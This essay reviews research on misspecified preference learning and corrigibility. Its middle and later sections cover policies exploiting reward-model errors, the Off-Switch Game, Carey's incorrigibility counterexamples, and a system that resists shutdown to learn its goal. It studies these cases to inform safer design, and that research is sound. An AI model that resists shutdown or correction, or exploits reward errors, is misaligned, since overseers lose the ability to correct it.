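Suppose 5% of prompts are hard and ε is 0.1, so that people split 60 to 40. Then κ is about 0.08, and after 1,000 prompts the theorem's lower bound on the loss is only 0.4% of γ. This bound shrinks towards zero as the learner sees more prompts, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

A second theorem assumes the learner can tell which prompts are hard. The learner can then reduce the expected loss to η after about ln(γ/η)/(2αε²) prompts. In the same example, reaching 1% of γ takes about 4,600 prompts. People need to answer only the hard ones, about 230. The budget in these theorems is therefore the number of prompts drawn, not the number of questions people answer.

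The definition of bias has a more serious problem. Suppose that 60% of people choose the better answer on a hard prompt in one world, and only 40% do in the other. If A is the better answer in the first world and B is better in the second, then 60% choose A in both. No number of votes could tell the worlds apart, so with two answers the worst-case loss would never fall below γ/2.

The proofs assume that 60% of people choose A in one world and 40% in the other, which describes people who are usually right but noisy. The theorems are therefore about how many noisy answers it takes to learn a preference, and they don't establish how many it would take to overcome biased ones. The paper describes experiments but reports no results from them.

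Gaikwad's practical advice still applies despite this problem. One recommendation is to estimate the bias from "held-out adjudicated comparisons", which someone has settled independently. If 60% of raters prefer a subtly wrong answer, a few dozen expert verdicts are more useful than any number of additional votes.

### Policy training changes the answers

A reward model can pass every check and then fail once a language model trains on its scores. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Wang and colleagues call the misspecification "decision-dependent" because the choice of policy determines which answers the reward model scores.

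Suppose 1% of a language model's answers get the top score because of an error in the reward model. A random comparison of two answers includes at least one of these about 2% of the time. If the system generates 16 answers and delivers the highest-scoring one, people receive a faulty answer 15% of the time. With 100 answers, this rises to 63%.

Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) that shows the result over a whole training run. As the policy moved away from the original language model, its score from the reward model kept rising, while its score from a stronger "gold" reward model rose and then fell. The developer should therefore repeat the random comparisons after each stage of policy training, using answers from the newly trained model.

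Ensembles offer some protection, because the system can discount answers on which the members disagree. Wang and colleagues list them among existing remedies, citing Eisenstein and colleagues (2024). But ensembles cannot help with an error that all the members share, like the one in Jiménez and colleagues' demonstration.

The three-answer example shows why using an ensemble cautiously can still fail. Suppose the ensemble is ten draws of θ made after the 400 answers, and each answer is given its lowest score from any member. The lowest θ is typically about 0.02, so a long answer scores 0.07 and an answer of length 10 scores 0.23. The longest answer available still gets the highest cautious score, because nearly all the members, including the one with the lowest θ, score longer answers higher.

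Wang and colleagues propose hedging against reward model errors that the model's output doesn't reveal. Their method considers every set of rewards within a total distance δ of the model's scores and picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap to the best policy under the same rewards. If the model scores the short, medium and long answers at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and δ is 1, the method gives the long answer 43% of the time, the medium one 33% and the short one 23%.

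With true utilities of 0, 1 and 0.2, this policy averages 0.42, which is well above the 0.2 from always giving the long answer but only slightly above the 0.40 from choosing at random. The hedge limits the damage without finding out what people want. In the language-model experiments, the method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, the standard training algorithm it modifies, and 0.79 for a more conventional robust method that maximises the worst-case reward.

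### Systems that defer because they are unsure

Some alignment proposals let the AI system decide when to stop asking. The system is designed to do what people want but is uncertain what that is, so it lets people correct it. The concern here is with systems that act on learned preferences, since a reward model alone cannot resist being shut down.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the standard model. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, proposing the action is worth 6 on average, because the person blocks it exactly when it would do harm.

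Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person is perfectly rational, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. When the person makes mistakes, whether waiting is best depends on how sure the robot is. If the person decides wrongly 10% of the time in this example, the robot waits only if it thinks the action has a less than 90% chance of being good. At 98%, acting is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 8.8.

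After 400 answers, the three-answer learner reached 98% certainty about a question that left out the best option. A robot that certain would proceed and treat an objection as a probable mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent "overconfident in its utility evaluations will be difficult to correct". They also show that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful. They leave misspecification to future work.

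Later papers refine the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for people who cannot rank two outcomes, perhaps because they have several utility functions in mind. Their preferences would be hard to represent with any single-score reward model.

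### Obedience with missing features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies misspecification directly. A robot infers a person's reward function from their orders, which are sometimes mistaken, and then does whatever is best under its estimate. If the robot's model class is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, because it can correct for the person's mistakes.

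In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than it would have with the right ones, and eventually did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer too many features to too few.

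Their paper includes an example with the same structure as the three-answer one. Three actions lie on a line, and no setting of the parameters makes the middle one best, so the robot never obeys an order to take it. Likewise, a system that scores answers only by length would never follow an order to give the medium-length answer.

Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders. It then takes each order by itself, fits the reward parameters to that order alone, and checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action. A robot with the right features nearly always passes this check. If the robot fails too often, it obeys all later orders. In their simulations, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

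Carey (2017) gives a counterexample in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, in which the robot's software treats a good action and a bad action as the same. The person keeps ordering the good action, and the robot passes the test because its predictions appear perfect given what its software can distinguish. It then performs the bad action every time. A developer who sorted comparisons only by length could similarly miss that a reward model ignores whether answers are true.

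Carey also shows how an error in the reward function can make the off switch fail. In one game, continuing is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and there is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error. With the error, the robot assigns continuing a value of either 2 or 54. Shutting down is worth 0, so no instruction can make it shut down. The person loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs any possible gain.

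If the robot is hard-coded to obey the shutdown command, the person can end up better off, and one simple strategy earns 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works, the faulty version avoids them. These are constructed cases with a severe error, so they show that deference can fail but not how often it would.

### When nothing is left to learn

A system that defers at first may stop deferring once it has learned all it can. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about it between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the approach, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper.

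In the article's example, a system is unsure whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples. When people try to switch it off, it might let them because they know what they want, but by its own standards it does better to resist, find out which of the two they prefer, and make that. If people want neither, the system ends up with a wrong goal and no remaining reason to defer.

Russell replies that this requires a prior that gives the truth zero probability, which designers should avoid. He argues that if the prior leaves out the exact truth but includes something 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the achievable value. He adds that a system would ask before doing anything that might be harmful. Yudkowsky answers that the system can stop asking before it is certain. It stops when it expects no further evidence to be worth collecting, and he argues that any learning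 rule anyone can now write down would by then have settled far from human values.

The central question in the article is whether the system could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Results on misspecified learning are directly relevant, because every misspecified model class excludes the truth and the posterior still narrows. A designer therefore doesn't have to do anything unusual to end up with a prior that rules out the truth.

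Russell's second point is sound if "0.1% different" refers to the value of what the system does. But a learner selects models by how well they predict the answers it collects. In the example where the long answer is worth 0.2, the model fits every comparison it sees, yet following its recommendation loses 80% of the achievable value. Yudkowsky's claim about every known learning rule is much stronger than these results support, because some misfits, such as failing to represent diminishing returns to length, don't change the recommendation.

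### Detecting that no hypothesis fits

A system could instead track whether any of its hypotheses explains what people do. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) adds a parameter β, which measures how closely the person's behaviour follows a given hypothesis. The robot infers β together with the person's goals. If β is low for every goal the robot can represent, none of them explains the person's behaviour well, and the robot can stop to ask.

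Their robot moves cups and represents three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, it identified the right goal with a high β. After a real person's less exact demonstration, it still identified the right goal, but with a lower β. When the person demonstrated keeping the cup away from their body, which none of the three features measures, the robot's belief spread over all the goals at the lowest values of β.

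In the three-answer model, the sign of θ represents the goal and its size represents β. After the 400 comparisons of short with long, β is about 0.1, so an alarm threshold of 0.3 would prevent the premature stop. But if 90% of the comparisons are medium against short and 10% are long against medium, with the long answer again worth 0, β is 0.78. That is close to the β of 1 for someone who really values each unit of length at 1, so the same threshold would miss the misfit.

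Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A robot may fit an unfamiliar preference fairly well with the features it has and wrongly treat what doesn't fit as noise, especially when its model is flexible. They expect that only much more human input would reveal the problem, and they call for research on how to ask for more diverse input.

Other researchers want shutdown to be independent of learned preferences. Carey argues for a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system, and says the system must have no incentive to remove or avoid this module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, in a class of decision problems that includes shutdown and reward tampering, maximising a single reward cannot guarantee all the properties that make a system correctable. It proposes separate safety rewards with strict priority over the task reward.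 An error in the learned preferences would then not by itself give the system a reason to resist shutdown, but the designers would still have to specify the safety rewards correctly.
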